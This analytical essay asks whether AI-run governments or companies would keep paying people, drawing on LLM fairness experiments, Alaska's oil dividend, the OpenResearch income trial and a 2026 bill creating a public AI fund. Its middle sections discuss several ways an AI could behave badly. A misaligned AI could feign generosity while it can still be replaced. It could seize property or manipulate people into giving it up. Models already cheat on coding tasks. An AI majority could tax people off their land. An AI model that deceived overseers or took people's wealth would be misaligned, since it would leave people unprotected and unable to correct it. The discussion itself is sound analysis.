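Tests of how today's language models divide money offer some evidence about the values ordinary training gives them, because they were not rewarded in training for sharing it. The simplest test is the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum with another who cannot refuse. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave away more than people did. A review, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), finds that language models are usually at least as fair and cooperative as people in bargaining and cooperation games.

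This generosity is limited evidence, because a model that gives away half of an imaginary 100 dollars loses nothing it could have used. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often had a strong preference for fairness, but that the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, significantly changed their behaviour.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) measured how much older AI models' generosity changed with the role they played. In its experiment, one player sent money to another, who decided how much to return. In the repeated version, Claude returned nothing in the role of a selfish person and 29% in the role of an unselfish one. ChatGPT-4 returned 19% and 53%. People in the same two roles differed less, returning 28% and 37%. If a government's system responded as strongly as these models did, the person who wrote its instructions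 would influence payments more than the system's usual generosity would.

A government divides other people's money, so the more relevant tests are those in which the model acts as a planner and gets no share. Suppose a planner has two items to give to Ana and Ben. The first is worth 10 to Ana and 9 to Ben, and the second is worth 8 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Giving both to Ana produces the most total value, 18, but leaves Ben with nothing. Giving Ben the first item and Ana the second produces 17, with 9 for Ben and 8 for Ana.

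Most of the models in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) put total value first unless the researchers told them to be fair, whereas people often chose the more equal division. When there was also money to hand out, people often used it to reduce inequality, but GPT-4o was the only model tested that did. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to live on transfers, but telling the models to be fair changed what they did, and a law could require that instruction.

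Models behave differently again when their own share is at stake. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same 1,500 questions that 150 people had answered, about four pirates dividing ten items of treasure. In one question, the respondent is a pirate who values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73 to her. She has to say whether that is acceptable, given that an equal share would be worth $59.

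The models applied stricter standards of fairness than people did. They were far more willing than people to accept a swap that helped somebody and hurt nobody, but they almost never accepted one that helped another pirate at their own expense, which people sometimes did. A more capable model's answers about fairness are not necessarily closer to people's. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the main models tested, gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 did so 67% of the time.

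Little of this research tests how models divide things between people and other AI systems. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) is part of new work on whether AI agents favour their own group, as people do even when the groups are arbitrary. Laurito and colleagues found that models prefer product descriptions written by AI, which gives some reason for concern, though choosing an advertisement is very different from deciding to cut a pension.

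People may be quicker to object when an AI system treats them badly than when a person does. In two experiments, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked 2,658 participants how appropriate they found various ways of splitting money. Participants judged eight of eleven splits less appropriate when a language model made them on somebody's behalf than when a person did, including every split that gave the decider's side more. A government that let AI cut benefits might face more anger than one that made the cuts itself. That anger would protect the payments only if people could still vote the government out.

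### Testing a ruler nobody can remove

In all of these experiments, researchers could ignore the system's answer, change its instructions or switch it off. They cannot test how it would behave if nobody could do those things. If they only pretended to give it permanent power, it might detect the pretence. If the power were real and the system behaved badly, they could not end the experiment.

A system that cared only about its own goals would have good reason to be generous while people could still replace it, so its record during that time would look the same as that of a system that cared about people. Elections have a similar weakness, since candidates also behave well before the vote, but voters can remove a bad choice a few years later.

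Even a perfect record in trials would leave some doubt. Suppose an AI system draws up 3,000 trial budgets and never cuts the payment to people. The chance of a cut in any one budget could still be as high as 0.1% (at the 95% confidence level). At that rate, with one budget a year, the chance of at least one cut would be nearly 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. A parliament could restore the payment the following year, but if an AI ruler could not be removed, people could only hope that it reversed the cut.

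The calculation also assumes that real budgets resemble the trial ones and that the system stays the same. An AI that governed for centuries would probably build successors to itself. It would also face situations that no tester had imagined, such as a shortage in which any energy used for people left less for machines.

### Three AI rulers and a shareholder

No test can settle whether a government run by AI would keep paying people, so the question has been left to argument. In 2026, writers on AI safety debated online whether someone with shares in an AI company might one day own galaxies. That depended on whether AI systems far more powerful than people would honor any existing claim to money, such as a share, a deed or a pension. The writers' answers depended mostly on which kind of AI system they had in mind.

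A misaligned system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Sceptics argue that it would ignore people's property claims, because a share is only a database entry enforced by courts and police, and the system would be stronger than both. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold once they had the power to do so. Even a system that followed the letter of the law could persuade people to sign their property away. Others reply that misaligned systems could differ greatly from one another, and some might respect property for the self-interested reasons Assadi gives. That is possible, but it is a weak basis for people to rely on for their income.

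A system devoted to human good might keep everyone alive and comfortable and still cancel the shares. It would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took power. In the earlier economy of 100 people, the five owners had 18.1 units each and the other 95 people had 0.1 each. If the system divided everything equally, each person would get 1 unit. The 95 would have ten times as much as before, while the owners, who would have bought shares for protection, would lose more than nine tenths of what they had.

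The last kind of system follows its developer's specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Under such specifications, a model should help its users and obey the law, as a company would expect of a good employee. A very powerful system that followed these rules might advise governments without overturning them, and property rights could remain because nobody had ordered the system to abolish them.

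The same reasoning applies to transfers, which are also set by law. A system that left existing law unchanged would keep paying pensions and basic incomes where they already existed, but it would not introduce a basic income in a country without one. People without property would therefore depend on the transfers their government had already enacted, or on their power to change the law later.

Critics doubted that AI systems would keep following their specifications. Models already cheat on programming tasks against their developers' wishes, so they may not have absorbed the rules in a way that would last if they gained great power. Defenders agreed that present methods are not good enough, but argued that if people survive at all, it will be because some method worked, and specifications could be that method.

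The critics also asked who could rewrite the document. An executive who wanted the system to obey only him would need his safety staff to help or stay silent, and would have to deceive his board and the government. Defenders thought this would be very hard to do in secret, but he might do it in small steps that each looked harmless, such as keeping a copy of the digital key that marks a new version as genuine. A whole company, or a company and a government together, could also rewrite the rules in their own favour without deceiving anyone inside.

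The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes a milder version of this in one of its endings. A committee of technology executives and government officials must approve any change to the AI's specification, and each member can read the others' conversations with the AI. People still use money and everyone has enough, but the richest person outside the committee has less power than anyone on it. Ordinary shareholders have no vote on what the AI values. Their shares keep their worth, and payments to everyone else continue, because the committee finds it convenient to leave the old system in place.

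### Pricing people out by law

AI systems that made the laws could take people's wealth through taxes, without having to seize it. One contributor to the debate imagined a world where 8 billion people do no useful work and 8 trillion AI systems do all of it. If each had one vote, people would have 0.1% of the votes. The AI systems could then tax land, or even matter, according to what machines could do with it. Someone whose flat had room for rows of servers would owe tax as if the servers were there.

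Land taxes are hard to avoid, which is a danger to people because they need somewhere to live. Anyone who could not pay the tax would have to sell, probably to an AI system or a company run by one.

The reply in the debate was that people should not keep all their wealth in land. If they also owned scarce commodities such as gold, or a fund of shares in many companies, their wealth would grow with the machine economy, and they could pay the tax from the gains without producing anything themselves.

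Whether this works depends on whether land rents or people's incomes grow faster. Suppose a data centre would pay 50,000 dollars a year for the land under a retired woman's home, and the tax takes 80% of that, or 40,000. Her fund pays her 50,000 a year, leaving her 10,000 to live on. If rents then rise by 8% a year and her income by 5%, the tax takes her whole income after about eight years. If rents rise by 5% and her income by 8%, the tax falls from 80% of her income to about 46% after 20 years. She could also move somewhere cheaper, as long as that land was not needed for machines too.

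The fund could miss the new companies where Millidge expects most of the growth, and existing companies could shrink her stake by issuing new shares. The reply also assumes that legislators who taxed her home heavily would leave her fund alone. They might, if they feared that a tax aimed at idle owners would one day reach them. But if they could agree to exempt themselves, diversifying would only give them more things to tax. Diversifying also wouldn't help people who have no savings.

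For those people, how the government uses the revenue matters more than the tax itself. A government could tax land heavily and still leave people better off if it returned enough of the money to them. If it shared the revenue equally among all 8 trillion voters, people as a group would receive 0.1% of it. Each person would get about a thousand times as much if only people received the money, but AI systems would have 99.9% of the votes on that choice.

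## Cash payments to everyone: Alaska's dividend and the income trials

No country yet pays all its people enough to live on, but the US state of Alaska has sent almost every resident a yearly payment since 1982. The money comes from investments the state bought with oil revenue, and nobody has to work for it. Alaska offers more than forty years of evidence on whether politicians keep paying everyone when they could spend the money on something else.

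### What Alaska's constitution protects

When oil from Alaska's North Slope began to bring in money in the 1970s, legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The amendment sends at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the fund (quoted in full in Winfree 2017, *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*). The state may use this money, called the principal, only for investments that produce income. To spend it on anything else, Alaskans would have to amend the constitution again.

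The fund's earnings are much less protected. Under the constitution, they go to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and since the 1980s the state has kept them in a separate reserve that legislators can spend through the yearly budget.

An ordinary statute sets how much of the earnings should go to residents. The state adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21% of the total and divides half of that among everyone who qualifies. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $20 billion and $2.1 billion would go to dividends. With 600,000 recipients, each would get $3,500.

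The legislature first planned to pay more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Adults and children now get the same amount. Refugees and permanent residents who are not citizens qualify too, so Alaska shares its oil money more widely among its residents than Qatar does. Newcomers must live in the state for a full year before they qualify, and people imprisoned for a felony during that year get nothing.

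### The veto of 2016

In 2016 the legislature followed the formula and voted an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker cut the amount to $695.65 million during what the state's attorney general called a fiscal crisis (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). Overriding him would have taken three quarters of all legislators, and they did not hold a vote. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what the legislature had intended.

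State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to commit revenue to a purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to control spending. Wielechowski argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" made an exception for the fund's earnings. If he was right, the statute had already committed the money to dividends, and the governor had nothing to veto.

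The state's supreme court rejected this in August 2017. Justice Winfree wrote that the 1976 exception covers only money going into the fund, and he found no sign that voters had understood it differently. Days before the 1976 vote, the governor had told newspaper readers that the legislature would be able to spend the fund's income. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The formula is still law, but it does not oblige the state to pay. American pensioners have no firmer claim to Social Security, as *Flemming v. Nestor* showed.

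Alaska's rules also make it easier to cut the dividend than to raise it. A governor can reduce an amount in the budget but cannot add to it, so the less generous side sets the dividend unless three quarters of legislators vote to override the governor. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, faced this limit in 2019, when the legislature approved $1,600 per person. Alaska Public Media's *Governor signs $1,600 PFD* (2019) quotes him saying he would have added the rest if he had the authority. The rest would have been roughly another $1,400 each.

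### Ten years of smaller dividends

Dunleavy proposed the full formula amount in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature had rejected every one by the spring of 2026 (Sabbatini, *First the House budget had no PFD*, 2026). For 2025 he proposed a dividend of about $3,900 (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025).

| Year | Full amount per person | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
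| 2016 | about $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2019 | about $3,000 | $1,600 |
| 2025 | about $3,900 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | more than $3,650 | $1,200 |

The dividend varied a good deal in other years. Alaskans received $1,100 in 2017 (Hughes, 2017, *PFD amount announced*), $3,284 in 2022, including $650 for energy costs, and $1,312 in 2023 (Juneau Empire, *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend*). The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after inflation. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that was worth about $3,300 in 2025 dollars (Juneau Empire, *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*), so the 2025 payment bought about 30% as much.

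The 2026 budget began with no dividend, though legislators called this a placeholder. A House committee then voted 6–5 for the full dividend. Most of the money was to come from a reserve that legislators can draw on only with a three-quarters vote in both chambers, and the committee's leaders said there were not enough votes. Residents eventually got $1,200 (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Of this, $200 was an energy payment, which Sabbatini's *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026) attributes to the state's extra oil revenue from the war in Iran.

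The fund itself has done well. It was worth $86.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). But the state now depends on it to help pay for public services. Each year the government may draw 5% of the fund's average value over five years. This draw provides more than 60% of the revenue that the state can spend freely, according to the corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund's First 50 Years* (2026). Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, according to the Juneau Independent.

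At the fund's current value, a 5% draw would be about $4.3 billion. A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people would take about a seventh of that, while the full formula would take more than half. To pay the full amount, legislators would have to cut services or start taxing people.

Alaskans therefore get some of the missing money back through schools, roads and low taxes, but poorer residents lose a larger share of their income. Cutting everyone's dividend by $2,650 has the same effect as charging every resident a $2,650 tax. That is about 13% of a $20,000 income and about 1.3% of a $200,000 income. An income tax could raise the same sum mostly from people with higher incomes.

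Alaska only partly supports the argument that a universal payment is safer because most voters receive it. That majority has kept the dividend going every year since 1982 but has not kept it from shrinking. Alaskans with jobs can cope with a smaller dividend, and might fight cuts harder if they had no other income. But a state that paid for both its services and its citizens' living costs out of AI profits would still have to decide every year how to split the money between them, as Alaska does.

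### Norway pays in services

Norway puts the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund and sends no dividend to individuals. Parliament transfers some of the money to the ordinary budget each year, under a guideline that transfers should average about 3% of the fund's value. On a fund of $1.7 trillion, that is $51 billion a year, or about $9,300 for each of Norway's 5.5 million people. Alaska's 5% draw comes to about $5,800 for each of its roughly 740,000 residents.

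Norway's money helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions, so ill or old people get much more of it than young and healthy people. A poor person with cancer is better off with free treatment than with an extra $9,300. The advantage of a dividend is that each person decides what to buy with it, whereas the government would make most of those decisions if all the money went into services.

Norwegians can live with this arrangement because they also have wages, pensions and cash benefits. If a country shared AI profits only through public services, a person with no income could see a doctor but not buy groceries. A country without wages would probably need to provide both services and cash.

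### What the dividend did to employment

Jones and Marinescu studied whether the dividend led Alaskans to stop working. Nearly everyone in the state received it, so they could not compare recipients with non-recipients. Instead, they combined data from other states to estimate what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend, using a simpler form of the synthetic control method in Eibl and Hertog's study of revolts.

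To study employment, Jones and Marinescu built the artificial Alaska from a weighted mix of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose the weights so that the mix resembled the real Alaska between 1977 and 1981 in its employment rate, industries, and people's age, sex and education. In those years, 63.9% of people aged 16 or over had jobs in both the real and the artificial Alaska. If the dividend discouraged work, the real Alaska's employment rate should have fallen below the artificial one's after 1982.

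Between 1982 and 2014, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than the estimate of what it would have been without the dividend. Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times, including for states and years in which no dividend began, and 94% of these trials produced a larger gap. Part-time work increased by 1.8 percentage points from a starting level of about 10% of the population, with the largest increase among married women. Some of them may have cut their hours, and others may have gone from not working to working part-time.

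Jones and Marinescu think two effects offset each other. Research on lottery winners suggests that extra income the size of the dividend would reduce the employment rate by 1.7 percentage points, because some people would stop working. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. From studies of local spending, Jones and Marinescu estimate that this spending would raise the employment rate by 1.0 point, leaving a net loss of 0.7 points.

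The data are too imprecise to confirm that explanation. The margin of error runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.3, so it includes the full 1.7-point loss with no offsetting jobs. The study does make a large fall in employment unlikely. Jones and Marinescu acknowledge that the dividend, worth about $3,900 a year to an average family, may be too small for anyone to leave a job over.

The extra jobs would also depend on shops and restaurants needing workers. If machines could do the same work more cheaply, Alaskans' spending would pay for machines, and the dividend would no longer create jobs to offset the work people gave up.

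### One thousand dollars a month for three years

A trial in Texas and Illinois tested a payment twelve times as large as Alaska's 2025 dividend. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the research organisation OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had often said that people might need a basic income as AI replaced them at work. Research grants, including public ones, paid for the trial's design and analysis.

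The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 from areas including Dallas and Chicago. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 in 2019, and none exceeded three times the federal poverty level. To keep people from losing benefits they relied on, the organisers excluded anyone on federal disability insurance or in subsidised housing, and any household that received Supplemental Security Income. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys. After two and a half years, 96% of all participants were still answering surveys.

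In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients' employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower than the control group's, and that recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. The payments reduced recipients' other income by about $1,800 a year.

Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, but their households lost about $3,200 a year in other income, or about 28 cents for each extra dollar received. That left the households about $8,200 a year better off.

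Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found little evidence that they used the security to find better jobs, start businesses or study, as supporters of basic income often hope. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. Their jobs did not get better, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Participants in their twenties may have studied more, but the evidence is weak.

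Recipients' spending rose most on everyday goods and services, and Mureithi reports that food, housing and transport made up more than half of the increase. The extra spending that recipients reported in surveys equaled only about 30% of the payments. Vivalt and colleagues think the true share was much higher, because people tend to forget purchases when they answer surveys and the recipients' savings had hardly grown.

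Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but by the second the difference from the control group had mostly disappeared. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found the same pattern for stress and for having enough to eat. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but neither their physical health nor that of children in their households improved. Three years may be too short for better dental care or less work to change blood test results.

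### What changes when the payment is permanent

Participants knew the money would stop after three years. In the last year they searched harder for jobs, and after the payments ended the employment gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Someone who expected $1,000 a month for life might leave work for good. But the recipients spent the money as it arrived instead of spreading it over decades, which suggests they responded mainly to the size of the monthly payment. A permanent payment would probably reduce work more than the trial did, but nobody can tell from the trial by how much.

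The drop in work is also a poor guide to an economy that no longer needs people's work. Today, when a recipient works less, her employer loses her work and the government loses some tax. Under full automation, a machine could do the job at no greater cost. The most common objection to basic income, that people would work less, is therefore much weaker in the situation for which AI companies' leaders propose it.

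More important for her, the trial's $1,000 a month came on top of other income, raising the average household's income by about 40%. Without wages, a single person would have only $12,000 a year, which is less than the 2025 federal poverty line of $15,650 and almost exactly what Supplemental Security Income pays today. The trial cannot show how people would live on that for decades, or how they would feel if everyone they knew had lost their jobs too. The fading gains in well-being came from payments that supplemented work, so they are weak evidence about how people would fare if payments replaced their wages.

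The trial's thousand recipients, spread over 19 counties, were too few to affect prices. If every tenant in Dallas had an extra $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more wherever builders were slow to add homes. Alaska's dividend reaches everyone at once, but it is much smaller than $1,000 a month. No trial has tested a payment that is universal, permanent and large enough to live on.

The trial also didn't test whether the payments would keep political support. The organisers had promised the money for three years and got most of the funding from one company, so no legislature had to choose each year between the payments and schools. Alaska's dividend is better evidence of how legislatures make that choice.

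### Four positions in 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, wants the federal government to send people regular cheques large enough to count as a "universal high income". *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes his prediction that work will be optional within 20 years, and perhaps within 10. Musk also says that people will have no need to save because there will be no poverty. Not saving would be risky even if he were right about the technology, because a person without savings would depend entirely on the next budget. In 2016, Alaskans who counted on the dividend formula got half of what they expected.

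Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes that if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He leaves open whether this would be a universal basic income or something narrower. He suggests paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. In the United States, people generally owe capital gains tax only when they sell an asset, so the heavy savers whom Trammell and Patel worry about could put off much of the tax by not selling.

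According to Knight, Altman said in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone are enough. He now favours public wealth funds, or a "universal basic compute" that would give each person a share of AI computing power. A stake in a growing economy can grow with it, whereas $1,000 a month stays at $1,000 until someone votes to raise it. Whether a share of computing power kept its value would depend largely on how the law defined it. A fixed number of processor hours would lose value as computing got cheaper, but a fixed fraction of all computing power might not.

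Mureithi warns that companies could use a guaranteed payment to win acceptance for automation while a few owners keep the gains. Public ownership would address part of that concern. Several American bills would fund payments from shares in AI companies or taxes on them.

Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks all of this is premature. He told Semafor that American unemployment was still 4.3% and that people would move into new work as machines took over some tasks. He cited trials in which recipients worked less without becoming more entrepreneurial or gaining lasting mental health benefits, which fits the OpenResearch results. He also objects to the cost, estimating that giving every American $1,000 a month would take $3.7 trillion a year, or 50% of the federal budget.

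### What $1,000 a month would cost

Paying 340 million people $1,000 a month would cost $4.08 trillion a year, or 55% of the roughly $7.4 trillion federal budget that Bourne's percentage implies. His $3.7 trillion would cover about 308 million people, so he must have counted fewer recipients. Leaving out residents who are not citizens would explain much of the difference. Paying only the roughly 265 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or 43% of the budget.

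Bourne is therefore right about the scale. Congress could not raise this much money by ending existing benefits, either. Social Security costs $1.5 trillion, and replacing it with $1,000 a month would halve the average retired worker's benefit.

The total overstates how much money would be redistributed, because taxpayers would receive the payment too. Suppose one person earns $20,000, another earns $180,000, and a 12% income tax funds a $12,000 payment to each. The first person pays $2,400 in tax and ends up $9,600 ahead, and the second pays $21,600 and ends up $9,600 behind. The payments total $24,000, but only $9,600 moves from the second person to the first.

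This offset would shrink as income became more concentrated. In the earlier example of an economy of 100 people, the five owners of AI systems would get back only 5% of what the government paid out. Nearly all the rest would be a transfer from them to people who owned no machines, so the owners' net loss would be close to the total cost.

But the economy might be much larger by then. The $4.08 trillion is roughly an eighth of American GDP today but would be about 3% of an economy four times as large. Bourne's objection that the country cannot afford the payment now is compatible with Amodei's view that it may be necessary later.

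Delay does more harm to a plan based on ownership than to one based on taxes. Congress can start a tax-funded payment quickly, and in 2020 its pandemic cheques reached people within weeks. A public fund has to acquire its assets first. To pay every American $12,000 a year from a 5% draw like Alaska's, a fund would need about $82 trillion, or 48 times the size of Norway's fund. Alaska's fund took about 50 years to reach $86.3 billion. If the government waited until wages had collapsed to start buying shares in AI companies, it would pay prices that already reflected the companies' success.

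## Public shares in AI companies: the proposals of 2026

A government could avoid paying those prices by requiring AI companies to give it shares, or by accepting shares that the companies offered. Politicians and companies proposed plans of both kinds in 2026. The plans differ in how much each person would get and how much say people would have over the companies.

### From charity to an off switch

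Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing income from capital by how much control over the capital they give ordinary people. Charity gives them none, because the owners can stop paying at any time. Under a universal basic income, people can vote for politicians who tax and regulate the companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital puts shares in people's own names, so they can vote as shareholders and collect dividends without relying on the state to pass them on. People would have the most control over machines that they could switch off themselves.

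The ranking depends partly on whom people need protection from. A fund with 30% of a company's votes has a good chance of replacing its managers. If 100 million people held the same 30% in separate accounts, most would probably never vote, and the managers could ignore them. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic fund might therefore give citizens more control over companies than separate accounts. But separate accounts protect people better from their own government, which could not redirect the dividends just by changing the budget.

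Control over a payment can matter more than its size. Suppose a basic income pays $12,000 a year, and each year there is a 10% chance that Congress abolishes it. A person would collect about $120,000 on average before the payments ended. If she instead got $6,000 a year from her own shares, with a 2% yearly chance of losing them, she would collect about $300,000. The shares are better for her only if she can live on $6,000 a year and they are that much safer. In the United States they probably are somewhat safer, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, while under *Flemming v. Nestor* pensioners have no property right in future benefits.

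People who wanted shares could also buy them with a basic income. Someone who invested a tenth of a $12,000 basic income every year at a 5% return would own about $80,000 in shares after 30 years, which would bring in $4,000 a year. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still hand out shares. First, people who have always lived on wages, or who trust the state to keep paying, might save too little. Second, a person who sells her voting shares gets all the cash, but everyone suffers if a few owners end up with power over the machines. Third, a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, and can buy into private companies that they cannot.

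### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious of the 2026 plans, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). It would make large AI companies transfer half of their stock to a federal fund. According to the tax scholar Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz had already proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in shares. They wanted the tax to give the public only limited powers over the companies.

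The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robots, or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10^25 calculations. Makers of chips, network equipment and data storage can qualify, and so can a business that only resells another company's model. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), one of the bill's practical problems is that a huge number of companies might count as AI companies.

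Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a founder who had owned 20% of the company would own 10%. Since the company would receive nothing for the new shares, each share would be worth about half as much as before. The fund would also get half of every class of stock, so founders could not protect their control by holding shares with extra votes.

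Sanders describes the tax as a one-time payment, but companies would owe more whenever they issued further shares, including shares used to pay staff. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has already given the fund half its stock and then raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund must own half of that, or $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion. This leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion instead of $50 billion, so they lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. They would have a strong reason to make the company borrow instead, or grow more slowly.

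AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Alphabet, for example, would have to split its AI business from anything outside the bill's definition, and the new AI company might lose the advertising profits that help pay for its research. The bill also bars any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this might stop an insurer from owning shares in one, though Sanders probably had parent companies in mind.

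The bill partly guards against the capital flight that worries Patel. An American company that moved its legal home abroad would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. But the bill exempts a company that does substantial business in its new home country, so one that moved its data centres there could escape the tax.

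### Seven commissioners with half the votes

A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose four members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and three from lists written by the House Speaker, and the Senate would have to confirm them all. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not hold AI shares during their five-year terms or work for an AI company for five years afterwards.

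The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law on the Federal Trade Commission contains the same words, but President Donald Trump dismissed one of its members, Rebecca Slaughter, in 2025. The Supreme Court let him keep her out of office while it considered the case. The terms of all seven commissioners under the proposal would also begin at about the same time, so a single president could appoint them all.

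The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, but not high returns. The directors it placed on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. With half the votes, the fund could block most proposals, and it could often choose most of the board as well because many small shareholders never vote. Sanders told AP that the public needs "a significant seat at the table" (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026).

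These goals can conflict with the payments. If the commission stopped a company from replacing 10,000 workers, those workers would keep their wages, but the company would earn less and everyone's dividend could fall. This might be worthwhile while people still had jobs to protect, but under full automation they would need the dividend more.

### One thousand dollars, if Congress votes for it

A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. But the estimate assumes that share prices would not fall when investors learned that the government would control half the votes. It also assumes that the whole dividend would go to individuals, though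 Congress could spend the same money on health care, education and housing.

The bill's text promises less than the summary. It only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, after administrative costs, and a separate law would have to provide the money. Congress could give people $1,000, $100 or nothing. Alaska's legislature has the same freedom and has often paid far less than the state's formula allows.

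The $82 trillion fund that could pay everyone $12,000 a year would be nearly 12 times as large as the one Sanders proposes. If his fund grew by 10% a year after paying its dividends, it would reach $82 trillion in about 26 years. At 20% a year, it would take between 13 and 14 years. People who lost their wages before then would need another source of income.

It is also unclear where the first $350 billion would come from. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies do not usually pay dividends. If they started, they would have to pay private shareholders as much as they paid the fund, for a total of $700 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, puts projected AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion in 2026. The dividends would exceed that amount, and would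 come from companies that want to spend all their money on data centres.

The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell its shares. The commission could perhaps still choose to sell some, and Avi-Yonah warns that if it did, there might eventually be no revenue left. This is too pessimistic. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to a quarter in 13 or 14 years. But if share prices rose by 7% a year, its remaining shares would be worth slightly more after each year's sale than all its shares were at the start of that year, so the public would lose votes much faster than income.

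Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing if the AI boom collapsed. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would soon lose part of it. The bill bases each year's payment on the average of that year's month-end prices. If the shares halved in price and did not recover, the next full year's dividend would drop from $1,029 to about $515. A five-year average like Alaska's would keep the first payment after the crash at about $926.

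Many people's investments would also lose value on the day of the transfer. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies with AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If everything they did counted as AI, the tax would take about 20% of the value of a fund that tracks the index. A worker with $50,000 in such a fund would lose $10,000, or about ten years of dividends. The real loss would be smaller, because only the separated AI businesses would owe the tax. Most of it would fall on rich people, who own most of the shares.

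### Oyster shells and the Constitution

The Congressional Research Service cautions that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality but does not specify the grounds. One likely argument is that the transfer would be a taking of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation. Courts do not normally treat a tax as a taking, so the case might depend on whether judges saw the transfer of half a company's stock as a tax.

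They would also have to decide what kind of tax it was. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here because so few states have large AI companies. Excise taxes, which fall on an activity such as selling petrol, are exempt. This may be why the bill calls its tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity".

In LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the government need not collect taxes in cash. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds in Chesapeake Bay. The case supports their argument about the form of payment much more than it supports the amount, because Maryland took a tenth of the packers' empty shells and did not seek seats on their boards.

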